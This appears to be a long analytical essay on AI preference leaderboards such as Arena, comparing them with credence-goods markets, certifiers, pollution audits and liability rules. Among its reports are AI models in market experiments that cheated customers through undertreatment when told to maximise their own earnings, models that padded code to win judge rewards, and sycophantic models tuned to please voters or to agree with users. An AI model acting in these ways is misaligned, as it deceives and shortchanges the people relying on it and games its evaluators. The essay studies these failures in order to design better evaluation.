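| Broken features recognised | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Working features recognised | 91.0% | 92.1% |
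| Average of the two rows above | 77.0% | 81.6% |

The first row is close to a detection rate, and trying the software raised it by eight percentage points. Agreement with human votes improved less. On 6,858 pairs of websites, it rose from 65.6% to 69.1% for one judge and did not improve for another. The judges also still had difficulty finding faults without a list of requirements to check, and ordinary voters have no such list.

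Trying the software had a larger effect on repairs. An agent that tested its own fixes repaired 75.5% of broken features within five attempts, compared with 55.4% for one that only reread its code. A stronger AI model decided which repairs had worked, so the reliability of these figures depends on that model's judgments.

This kind of judging also reduces the reward for padding. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that models trained with judges that did not use the website learned to write longer and longer code. Judges that used the website avoided this problem. Chi and colleagues found that a reward based only on using the website produced 35.7% less code than one based on reading the code. The use-based reward also raised the share of websites that could run from 81.3% to 88.5%. In the garage model, a test drive removes the incentive to install extra parts because the driver cannot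 see them and they do not make the car run better.

### Helping voters notice more

Voters could also have better tools and more time, but the evidence on this is less encouraging for people than for AI judges. Wen and colleagues hired student programmers who could run the code but still approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. Running a program reveals an error only if the rater thinks of a test that triggers it.

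A leaderboard could at least discount votes from people who never tried the product. For their comparison with human votes, Chi and colleagues kept only battles in which users had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. Such a filter is easy to apply to websites, though it doesn't distinguish users who tested a site's buttons from those who only looked at its colours. It is less useful for text, since someone can spend ten minutes on an answer about how long rice keeps without finding out whether it is correct.

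For text, Arena could show voters the results of its claim checks, or another AI model's critique of the answers, before they vote. Either would raise the detection rate when it is right. But a voter who cannot judge the original answer may not be able to judge the criticism either, so a confident but mistaken critique could persuade them to change a correct vote.

Showing voters the checks would also make their votes less independent of the checks. At present, an error by the checkers affects only a quarter of the combined score. If voters followed the checkers' advice, the same error would affect the votes too. A record of which files an agent opened is safer to show, because it is a fact about the session that voters can weigh for themselves.

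### Questions with no answer key

Many questions have no correct answer to check against, such as whether a family should support a new tax to clean up its rivers. Economists who survey people about such choices have the same problem because a cleaner river has no market price. They test whether the answers change when they should. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) applied this test to six AI models by asking them to advise a household on how to vote on water quality improvements. They varied the tax, the size of the improvement, the area it covered and the household's income.

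Support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when a household earning $75,000 a year would pay $3,000 a year for five years. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, almost never supported the tax at that level. An improvement should also be worth at least as much as any smaller improvement it includes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed a version of this test in five of eight comparisons, where they valued cleaner water across a region less than cleaner water in one local area within it.

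A voter would rarely catch such a mistake, because each answer may look sensible alone and the inconsistency appears only when someone asks the question again with different numbers. A leaderboard could do this automatically by repeating users' questions with one relevant detail changed. It would need to choose the detail carefully, since many areas have no theory as clear as the rule that people buy less when the price goes up.

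Consistent advice can still be bad. The two newest models passed every test of this kind that could be scored, but they valued the improvements at about four and six times what people in the original survey did. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could also pass by following a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance, without weighing the proposal.

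## Certification and who pays the certifier

A coat buyer will probably never visit the farm named on the label, but a certifier can. The buyer still can't judge the wool herself, but she can read the certificate before she pays, which turns a credence attribute into a search attribute. The certificate helps her only if the certifier measures what she cares about and reports it honestly. A leaderboard rank works as a certificate for AI models, and the company that publishes the best-known leaderboard now earns much of its money from the developers it ranks.

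### How much a certifier reveals

Sellers of good products often want a certificate even when no one requires one. Asseyer and Weksler trace the usual explanation, called unravelling, to several papers from around 1980. Suppose three makers sell wool coats worth 10, 6 and 2 to buyers, who cannot tell them apart and so pay the average of 6. The maker of the best coat gains 4 by proving its quality. The other two coats are worth 4 on average, so the maker of the middle one now gains by proving its quality too. Buyers can then infer that any coat without proof is the worst.

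This argument assumes that proof is inexpensive and exact. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers who choose what to reveal. He found that in a class of markets, a certifier without rivals does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and can still capture much of the value of the trade.

The reason is easier to see with a fourth maker, whose fake wool is worth nothing to buyers. The certifier charges every maker the same fee, and makers pay it if doing so leaves them no worse off.

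| What the certificate shows | Fee | Makers who pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Exact quality | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Exact quality | 7.3 | 1 | 7.3 |
| Only that the wool is real | 6 | 3 | 18 |

With exact grades, the maker of the best coat sells it for 10 and keeps what is left after the fee. The certifier cannot raise the fee to take the rest without losing the other makers. If the certificate shows only that the wool is real, all three real coats sell for 6, their average value. Buyers assume that a coat without a certificate is fake and will pay nothing for it, so even the best maker will pay a fee of 6, and the certifier takes all 18. Buyers pay a fair price on average but cannot tell a coat worth 10 from one worth 2.

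A rival certifier could break this arrangement by selling exact grades for 3. The best maker would switch, because he would keep 7 instead of nothing. The simple certificate would then cover coats worth only 4 on average, which would give the middle maker a reason to switch too. Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

Makers also have little reason to improve a coat that already passes. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models a market in which the seller chooses how good to make the product. In that model, a certifier raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers could see it for themselves.

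Pass marks and exact grades are both common. *Coarse Grades* cites two American energy labels as examples. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost. One advantage of pass marks is that a middling seller who would refuse an exact grade may be willing to apply for a pass.

Unlike Lizzeri's vague certifier, Arena's public leaderboard gives hundreds of models a score to the nearest point. The score is an honest summary of votes, but it doesn't certify accuracy, so readers who take a model's rank as proof that its answers are true are misreading it.

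In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025), then a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), hoped that "Arena-tested" would become "the Good Housekeeping seal for AI" and looked forward to models reliable enough for hospitals to trust their diagnoses. Millions of users can tell whether a diagnosis is clear and reassuring, but very few of them know enough to judge its accuracy.

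### When sellers improve the grade and not the product

An honest certificate can still do harm if sellers find an easier way to earn it than improving. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but doctors know things about their patients that no formula includes. Surgeons could therefore improve their figures by turning away the riskiest cases.

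In a 2003 paper, the economist David Dranove and three colleagues studied how report cards affected elderly heart patients. They found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they concluded that in the short run, spending rose on balance and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

Arena blocks the surgeons' method fairly well. It draws the models at random, so a developer cannot send the hard questions to a competitor. However, a developer can still test several versions of its model in private and choose which one to release.

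### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The surgeons' figures were at least accurate. It is worse when the certifier has a reason to lie. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this, from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

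The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, despite rules that looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

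The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers put about half of them under a new system.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees | Fixed, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Back-checks | None that affected auditors | 20% of readings, unannounced |
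| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

In a back-check, staff from an engineering college measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. The colleges that did this were not allowed to audit factories of this class, so they were not competing with the auditors for work. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

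Under the existing system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory meeting the legal standard, and suspiciously many readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. On average, auditors under the existing system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-checks found. Auditors under the new system reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those under the existing system, closing at least half of that gap.

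Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems, and the difference remained. The difference therefore came from the incentives, not from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The new system also reduced factories' pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, according to an independent survey about six months after the last audits. The reductions were largest at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had penalized about a tenth of the factories that later submitted audits by cutting off their water or electricity.

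Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a fixed fee does little good if a factory can secretly pay extra for a clean report, and back-checks do little good if factories can keep hiring the most lenient auditor. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

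### Arena's money

Donations and grants funded Arena at first. SiliconANGLE (2025) names a16z, Google's data science platform Kaggle and the cloud company Together among the early funders, so some of the money came from a company whose models were on the leaderboard. When LMArena announced that it was forming a company, it wrote that it had not fully worked out the business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations.

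LMArena began selling a product called AI Evaluations in September 2025. Developers and other businesses that buy it get a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users. They also get samples of the underlying feedback and a guaranteed delivery date, according to LMArena. The main customers are the model developers themselves, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, according to Zhang's company profile, *LMArena*.

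| Date | Funding round | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | Not given | Paid product not yet launched |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | None | Not given | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so the figure that Angelopoulos announced in June means roughly $8 million a month. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), Angelopoulos acknowledges that customers pay for what they use and that the revenue is not recurring. A large developer that is unhappy with Arena can therefore buy less the next month, which puts Arena in a similar position to an auditor in Gujarat who hoped for next year's contract.

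Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round, and a16z, Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital joined, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. Some of the certifier's owners therefore also own shares in the companies it certifies. Because the two lead investors backed competing developers, their interests may partly cancel out, but that doesn't help a small developer without such investors.

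### Arena's safeguards

Arena has promised neutrality since before it had a product to sell. In April 2025, the team wrote that its leaderboard "will never be biased towards (or against) any provider". On the podcast Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, Angelopoulos compared the public leaderboard to a charity and said developers cannot pay to get on or off it.

Several rules support the promise. LMArena committed to using the same method for every publicly released model, regardless of LMArena's commercial interests, and to flexible prices for non-profit institutions and developers of open models. Under Arena's evaluation policy, at least a fifth of battles involve only public models. Once the site starts testing a public model, it will not stop, and it publishes the score whatever the result. This prevents a developer from withdrawing a released model that is doing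 badly, but a developer can still withdraw an unreleased model at any time.

Arena also says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with its published code and data, but it releases only a small fraction of the votes. When LMArena announced its January round, it reported 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 published battles, or about three for every thousand votes. Outsiders can check that the code does what Arena describes, but they can't confirm the live scores because most of the votes behind them are private.

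Gujarat's auditors also worked under sensible written rules, yet 29% of readings were false passes. Arena's rules may well work much better, but having written rules is weak evidence of that.

### The evidence on bias

Nobody has produced evidence that Arena changed a score for a paying customer. The main evidence of unequal treatment is still the study of private testing by Singh and colleagues. Their records end in April 2025, five months before Arena began selling evaluations, so they cannot show whether payment has made any difference.

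Some of what Arena has published since then is evidence against crude favouritism. Its factuality ranking lowers the scores of many Claude and Gemini models, although Anthropic and Google are reportedly among its main customers. Arena could have left that ranking unpublished if it wanted only to please them.

Arena decides which style features to correct for, how much weight to give checked facts, and which ranking readers see first. Each choice moves some developers up and others down, and an honest statistician could defend several options. There is no sign that customers have influenced these decisions, but an outsider would have trouble detecting such subtle bias.

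Research on credit ratings suggests a better test. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. A researcher could similarly compare Arena's scores with those of a leaderboard that takes no money from developers, and check whether the gap grows with what each developer spends at Arena. Arena would have to publish what its customers pay.

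Arena has a different conflict of interest even if it reports every score honestly, because it sells developers detailed information about what its users like. LMArena describes this information as feedback on how to improve their models. An exam board that sold tutoring for its own exam would have the same problem. Even if it marked every paper fairly, grades would become a worse guide to knowledge as more pupils paid to learn what the examiners reward. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the paid product makes the visible cues easier to manipulate, especially for developers who can afford it. But when users recognise good work, as they may with a website they can try, the same feedback helps developers make better products.

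### Benchmarks written by experts

One alternative is to have experts decide in advance what a good answer must contain. An expert writes a task and a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A grader marks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is the share of the total weight that those criteria carry.

For the earlier question about whether two medicines are safe together, a pharmacist might give five points for warning about the dangerous effect on the heart, two for advising the patient to call a doctor and one for mentioning drowsiness. The fluent answer that mentions only drowsiness would get one point out of eight. Rubrics can therefore reveal the undertreatment that claim checking misses, and padding earns no points unless the expert asked for it.

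Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia released ProfBench in 2025. People with doctorates in physics or chemistry, or with business degrees and experience in finance or consulting, wrote its tasks and criteria. They also made more than 7,000 individual judgements of models' answers against those criteria.

This kind of expertise is expensive. If an expert takes ten hours to write and test one task and charges $100 an hour, a hundred tasks cost $100,000 before anyone has graded an answer. With thirty criteria per task, grading each new model takes 3,000 judgements. Nvidia's researchers therefore used AI judges to make grading much cheaper, but had to correct for the judges' tendency to favour their own models.

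Rubrics also cover only the questions that somebody thought to write, in a few professions, while Arena's users ask about anything. The expert who writes a rubric may not foresee a good answer that takes another approach. Developers can train on rubrics once they are public, so a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful over time, while users keep supplying new questions. A ranking based on votes is probably still the better guide for someone choosing a model to help with family emails.

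Expert grading does not remove the conflict of interest either. Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies whose models its ProfBench benchmark grades, and it also makes its own models. Scale AI markets its SEAL evaluations as the work of experts, but Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, according to Zhang's profile. The developers that pay Arena are customers who can leave, whereas Meta owns nearly half of a company that grades its models. A reader who distrusts Arena because of its income has at least as much reason to ask who owns the alternatives, though neither Nvidia's business nor Meta's stake shows that the grades are biased.

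### What a leaderboard could copy from Gujarat

The comparison with Gujarat is limited because the auditors there could measure pollution correctly but had a reason not to. Arena's voters have no reason to lie, but they often cannot tell whether an answer is true. Changing who pays will not help a voter who doesn't know how long cooked rice keeps, but it can give better incentives to the people who run the ranking and any experts or fact-checkers they hire.

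Developers cannot choose their voters on Arena, so it already has a form of random assignment, but they can still choose which leaderboard to advertise, just as a factory could choose its auditor. If several organisations did the expert grading or fact-checking, a coordinator could assign models to them at random and publish every result.

Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy. The checkers should test whether the answers were right instead of collecting more votes. The Berkeley graduate students who re-judged battles with a search engine took three to five minutes per battle. At that speed, checking 1,000 randomly chosen battles would take 50 to 83 hours and would show, to within about three percentage points, how often the less accurate answer had won. Even if specialists spent an hour on each battle at $100 an hour, the cost would be $100,000, a little over 1% of Arena's monthly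 revenue in June.

A sample of that size could test the leaderboard as a whole but not individual models, since it would include only about five answers from each of the board's 427 models. It could also test Arena's AI fact-checkers if outsiders examined a random selection of their verdicts.

The back-checkers should not depend on Arena for work. Since February 2026, Arena has run a programme that funds independent academic research on evaluation, and it could pay for such a study. The study would be more convincing if someone else chose the researchers and Arena agreed beforehand to let them publish whatever they found.

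Paying for accuracy suits hired graders better than volunteers. A leaderboard could copy the second-year bonus by paying experts more when their judgements match the back-checks. Paying ordinary voters this way might drive away people who came to try out models for fun, and would attract others who look up only the facts they expect the checkers to test.

Central payment would do the most to remove the conflict of interest, but it is the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. Developers could pay fixed fees into a common fund that hires the evaluators, so that no developer could punish a bad score by taking its business elsewhere. In Gujarat, a regulator required the audits, and the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. Only a law could compel AI developers to contribute to such a fund. A voluntary fund would first lose the developers unhappiest with their scores,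 whose payments create the pressure on evaluators. Businesses that use AI could pay instead, as investors pay some credit rating agencies, but each would prefer to read a ranking that others had paid for.

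## Liability, reputation and second opinions

A certificate informs buyers before they choose a seller. Other remedies work later, when a seller is held liable for failed work, loses customers who remember it, or is contradicted by another expert. Economists have tested these remedies in laboratories and repair shops, and recently in simulated markets of AI models.

### The garage as a laboratory game

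In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) turned the garage model into a game for 936 students. As in the earlier example, a solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, the cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and the expensive one 6, and half of the problems were major. Sellers posted prices, and customers decided whether to buy. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6. The students played in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds and earned about 14 euros each.

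The researchers switched four conditions on and off in every combination, which gave 16 versions of the game. Two of the conditions were the garage model's rules, liability (no undertreatment) and observable treatment (no overcharging). The other two were reputation, which let customers recognise sellers they had met before, and competition, which let them choose among four sellers instead of being matched with one.

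The table gives the results without reputation or competition.

| | Neither rule | Observable treatment | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Major problems undertreated | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Minor problems overtreated | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Minor problems overcharged | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

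In theory, this market should collapse without liability or observable treatment and work perfectly with either one. With liability, the results came close to the prediction. Observable treatment made no detectable difference, and customers with it earned 1.06 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying away. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had opened their survey with the advice about the part in the boot, but in this study with Sutter they concluded that observable treatment was practically no help.

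Making treatment observable works only if sellers earn the same mark-up on each treatment, and they posted such prices only about 4% of the time. They most often posted 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because an honest seller and her customer would split the gains from either treatment equally. But the seller earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, so she has a reason to undertreat.

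Even equal mark-ups did not make all sellers honest. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 on either treatment. A customer with a minor problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment but only 2, the same as the seller, from the expensive one. Sellers who posted these prices overtreated 38% of minor problems. Dulleck and colleagues think that some sellers disliked earning less than their customers, and overtreated because it reduced the customer's gain without reducing their own. Other sellers were more honest than the theory assumes. With neither rule in force, 27% gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

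### Reputation and competition among the students

When neither rule applied, reputation raised customers' purchase rate from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. It did not reduce undertreatment, which was 56%. Customers trusted sellers more without earning more, and Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may have made them too trusting.

Competition cut the average price paid from 7.08 to 5.35 and brought in more customers, but sellers then undertreated 73% of major problems. Observable treatment did help once customers could choose their seller. The market achieved 34% of the possible gains with observable treatment and competition, and 46% when customers could also recognise sellers. With liability and competition, it achieved 92%.

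A record of an AI agent's work is probably most useful to people who can use it to choose another agent, such as the leaderboard's readers rather than its voters.

Reputation should work less well on a leaderboard than it did in the game. The students learned their earnings after every round, so a customer always found out when a seller had undertreated him. Only 32% of customers bought in the round after being undertreated, compared with 57% after a successful treatment. Reputation had a much larger effect in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers discovered all cheating. A voter who believes that cooked rice keeps for ten days may never learn that this is wrong.

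The software also enforced the game's liability rule perfectly. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that real liability requires proof that a treatment failed, and that failure is often partly due to bad luck. A repaired car may break down weeks later for another reason. A false date in an AI answer is easier to prove than a bad repair, but a missing warning is harder to prove because someone must first decide what the answer should have included.

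### The same market with AI models

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had people and copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a single round of a similar game, with four experts competing for four consumers. When Claude played both roles, every consumer bought if liability applied, and none did otherwise.

Human consumers were more trusting, and about two-thirds of them approached a human expert both when neither rule was in force and when treatment was observable. When the expert was a copy of Claude told to maximise the expert's earnings, only 44% to 50% approached it without a rule. Consumers were right to be cautious, because Claude gave the cheap treatment every time. Under a reliable liability rule they did not need to trust the AI, and 77% or 78% of them bought whether the expert was a person or an AI model.

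Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal, such as maximising their own earnings or the combined earnings of both sides. With neither rule in place, 80% of consumers bought if they could see the goal, compared with 66% if they couldn't. When the goal was visible, the share of experts who chose a self-interested one fell from 53% to 11%.

The experiment's results may not carry over to developers publishing their models' goals. In the experiment, the stated goals were always the ones Claude had been given, and the experts did not know that consumers would see them. A developer could write its statement to attract customers, and training may produce a model that doesn't match the statement anyway, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

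In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 in both roles. They ran 600 one-round markets, 50 for each combination of rule and instruction. The table shows how many AI consumers approached an expert.

| Instruction to the expert | Neither rule | Observable treatment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |
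| Maximise your own earnings | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Care only about fairness | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximise both sides' earnings | Almost 100% | 100% | 100% |

The experts in the first row charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and intended to give it to everyone. A consumer could expect to gain only 1 (half of 10, minus 4), less than the 1.6 they could have taken instead, so the 100% is not a success for observable treatment. The experts who maximised both sides' earnings attracted consumers with very low prices, some below cost, which a real business could not copy for long.

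Erlei and Meub then ran markets for 16 rounds, without a liability condition. Prices fell and most consumers soon bought, but the experts didn't become more honest. The next table compares how often sellers undertreated major problems in these markets and in the students' markets with competition.

| Sellers | Neither reputation nor observable treatment | Reputation | Observable treatment | Both |
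|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no instruction | Almost 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, both sides' earnings | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

A one-sentence instruction changed the AI experts' honesty far more than reputation or observable treatment did. The AI consumers bought whenever prices were low enough and rarely worked out what incentives those prices gave experts. Being able to recognise experts sometimes reduced consumers' earnings. With self-interested experts, a group's four consumers earned $55 in total over the 16 rounds if they could recognise experts and $160 if they couldn't, while staying out would have earned them about $102. With uninstructed experts, they earned more with recognition ($184) than without it ($103). Each condition had only 15 markets, so these differences may not be stable.

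The setting may also have encouraged cheating. The prompts told each model to play a participant and find a strategy. When liability did not apply, the prompts reminded experts that they had no legal duty to solve the customer's problem. GPT-5.1 may well be more honest when someone asks it about a medicine. The experts always knew the right treatment, so the experiment did not test honest mistakes. Still, it gives little reason to expect AI judges to discipline AI sellers better than people do.

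### Do good ratings go with good hidden quality?

A leaderboard could still be a good guide to accuracy if the models that please voters also tend to be accurate. Research on repair shops offers some support for this. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tampered with computers and sent undercover customers to German shops to have them repaired. Shops with better online ratings charged less for the same repair. Reviewers mostly commented on friendliness and whether the repair worked, and said little about price, but their ratings still helped to identify the shops that didn't overcharge.

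The result depended on which reviews the researchers counted. Yelp, a review site, separates the reviews it recommends from those it considers less reliable. Among the less reliable ones, more positive reviews were associated with higher prices, perhaps because some shops had bought or written them. Arena's filters against spam and partisan voting are therefore useful.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a less encouraging result from a study by Schneider, who took a car to garages undercover. He sometimes said that he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and sometimes that he was about to move away. The prospect of a regular customer did not reduce unnecessary or neglected repairs. Garages competed for his future business on the diagnosis fee, which he could easily see and which was about 37% lower on average when he might return.

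The evidence from teaching is worse still. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same syllabus and exams. In introductory calculus, the professors mark the exams jointly, so a lenient professor cannot raise her own students' grades. Students must also take more advanced courses afterwards, and their performance in those courses shows how much they retained.

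Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better evaluations, but on average their students did worse in later courses. The calculus professor who ranked last for later achievement ranked sixth in student evaluations and seventh for results in the introductory course. Less experienced professors without doctorates tended to produce better results at first and worse ones later. Carrell and West note that all the professors saw the exam in advance and had to decide how much time to spend on material that would raise current scores but have little lasting value. Students seem to have given better evaluations to the professors who prepared them for the exam.

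The negative relationship may not hold everywhere. In an earlier version of their paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West described evaluations only as "poor predictors" of later achievement. Even so, a student who spends months with a professor has far more evidence for a judgment than a voter who reads two answers.

The relationship between visible and hidden quality probably differs between the repair shops and the professors. A well-run shop may be friendly, competent and honest for the same reasons, so its ratings reveal something about its prices. A professor faces Holmstrom and Milgrom's trade-off, because time spent on exam technique leaves less for deeper understanding.

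A large gap between two AI models on a preference leaderboard probably reflects a difference in general ability, so it is some evidence of which is more accurate. A small gap near the top is much weaker evidence, because it may mainly reflect how developers tuned their models to please people.

### Second opinions from people

A customer who can't judge a diagnosis can ask another expert. In laboratory experiments that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, this option reduced overtreatment, but the market as a whole gained only if a second visit was cheap.

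Second opinions have been less successful in field experiments. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), in *On the value of second opinions*, tested whether customers benefit from telling a computer repair shop that they have already seen another expert. Telling the shop did not lead to more successful repairs or lower prices. The researchers suggest that a shop may infer from the earlier visit that the customer will accept its offer, because seeing a third expert would take more time and probably save little.

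Swiss dentists behaved in much the same way. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 of them. Treatment was recommended by 27% of dentists when he said he was waiting for another opinion on his X-ray and by 29% when he didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. In India, life insurance agents gave better advice to customers who reported a bad recommendation from another agent, but mentioning earlier advice made no difference overall.

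Telling an expert what you suspect can also backfire. In another part of their experiment, Kerschbamer and colleagues loosened the memory modules in laptops and had some customers report a vague diagnosis from the internet. A correct diagnosis saved them little, while a wrong one raised the price substantially. Someone who asks a second AI model to confirm the first one's answer takes a similar risk, since models tend to agree with beliefs that users state. Giving the second model only the question is safer.

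These field experiments tested whether experts behave better when they know about a rival. On Arena, the benefit would have to come from what the voter learns from the second opinion, which every battle provides without her having to search for it. If one answer gives four days for the rice and the other ten, she at least learns that one of them must be wrong.

### When two models make the same mistake

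A second answer is useful only if the two models don't make all the same mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each model is wrong 20% of the time. The table shows how much a voter can learn from the two models agreeing.

| When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong | The models agree | The answer they agree on is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time (unrelated errors) | 68% | 94% |
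| 50% of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the second answer adds no information, but a voter who sees two models agree will probably feel more confident. Models learn from many of the same web pages, so they are likely to share some errors, especially ones that many pages repeat, such as the Eiffel Tower's old height.

When two answers disagree, the voter has reason to suspect an error, but she can't tell from the disagreement alone which answer is right. If she then chooses the better-presented one, the disagreement hasn't improved the ranking. She needs to look up the fact or ask a third source that doesn't share the others' errors.

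### A penalty for proven falsehoods

The closest thing to liability on a leaderboard is a rule that deducts points from a model when someone proves one of its claims false. Arena's factuality ranking already has a similar effect, because the less accurate answer tends to lose the fact-check. A points penalty is weaker than the laboratory liability rule, which made undertreatment impossible, because it penalizes false claims but doesn't prevent them.

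To remove the incentive to make false claims, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain. Suppose an impressive but false claim raises an answer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and checkers catch 80% of such claims. The penalty for each one caught must then be at least 5/0.8, or 6.25 points. Arena can check only a random sample of battles, as long as the ranking weights the sample as if it represented every battle.

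The main drawback is unfair penalties. Arena's checks imply an average of about 4.35 true claims and 0.65 false ones per text answer. If checkers catch 80% of the false claims but also reject 5% of the true ones, they will penalise 0.52 false claims and 0.22 true ones per answer, so about three penalties in ten would be undeserved. Developers would need a way to appeal. If a human reviewer took five minutes per disputed claim at $100 an hour, 10,000 appeals would cost about $83,000.

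A strict penalty could also make models too cautious. Dulleck and colleagues note that sellers who are liable but can't always diagnose correctly have a reason to overtreat. A developer might similarly train its model to add warnings to everything or to avoid definite statements. Arena relies on voters to punish empty answers, and a larger penalty for false claims would make this more important.

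### Votes revised after use

A leaderboard could also ask people to vote again after using an answer. Arena's agent leaderboard partly does this, because several of its signals come from users who may have tried the work. In text battles, Arena would have to keep the models' names hidden until the second vote.

Many people would not come back to revise their votes. If 5% did, a model would need 20,000 battles to collect 1,000 revised votes, which would delay the ranking of new models. Paying people to return would help. At $5 per revised vote, collecting 1,000 for each of the 427 models on the text leaderboard would cost about $1.1 million, since each battle counts for two models.

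Revised votes would also be based on one-sided evidence. A programmer usually tries only the code she preferred, so she may discover that it crashes without learning that the other program would have crashed too. For code, it would be fairer and easier to run both programs automatically on the same tests. For a recipe or travel plan, the user would have to try both or judge only one. A later vote would still not help with credence attributes such as the storage time for rice.

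### Another answer before the vote

Arena could show the voter a third answer, from a model that isn't competing in the battle. If all three models are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a voter who sides with the majority when the first two disagree will choose correctly 80% of the time, instead of half the time by guessing. She will do worse if the third model tends to make the same mistakes as one of the competitors, so it should at least come from a different developer than either competitor.

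Producing three answers instead of two would increase both the computing needed and the amount voters have to read by roughly 50%, and some voters would skim or leave. The third answer would also give an advantage to models that resemble the one that wrote it, even when they share its mistakes. A model that was right when the others were wrong could lose votes for disagreeing with them.

A small trial could show whether the benefit outweighs these problems. Arena could take battles in which the first two answers disagree about a checkable fact, add a third answer to some of them at random, and compare the votes in the two groups. If the third answer raised the share of votes for the more accurate answer from 50% to 55%, about 1,600 battles in each group would usually be enough to detect the increase. Arena already checks far more battles than that, so the trial would add little to its costs.
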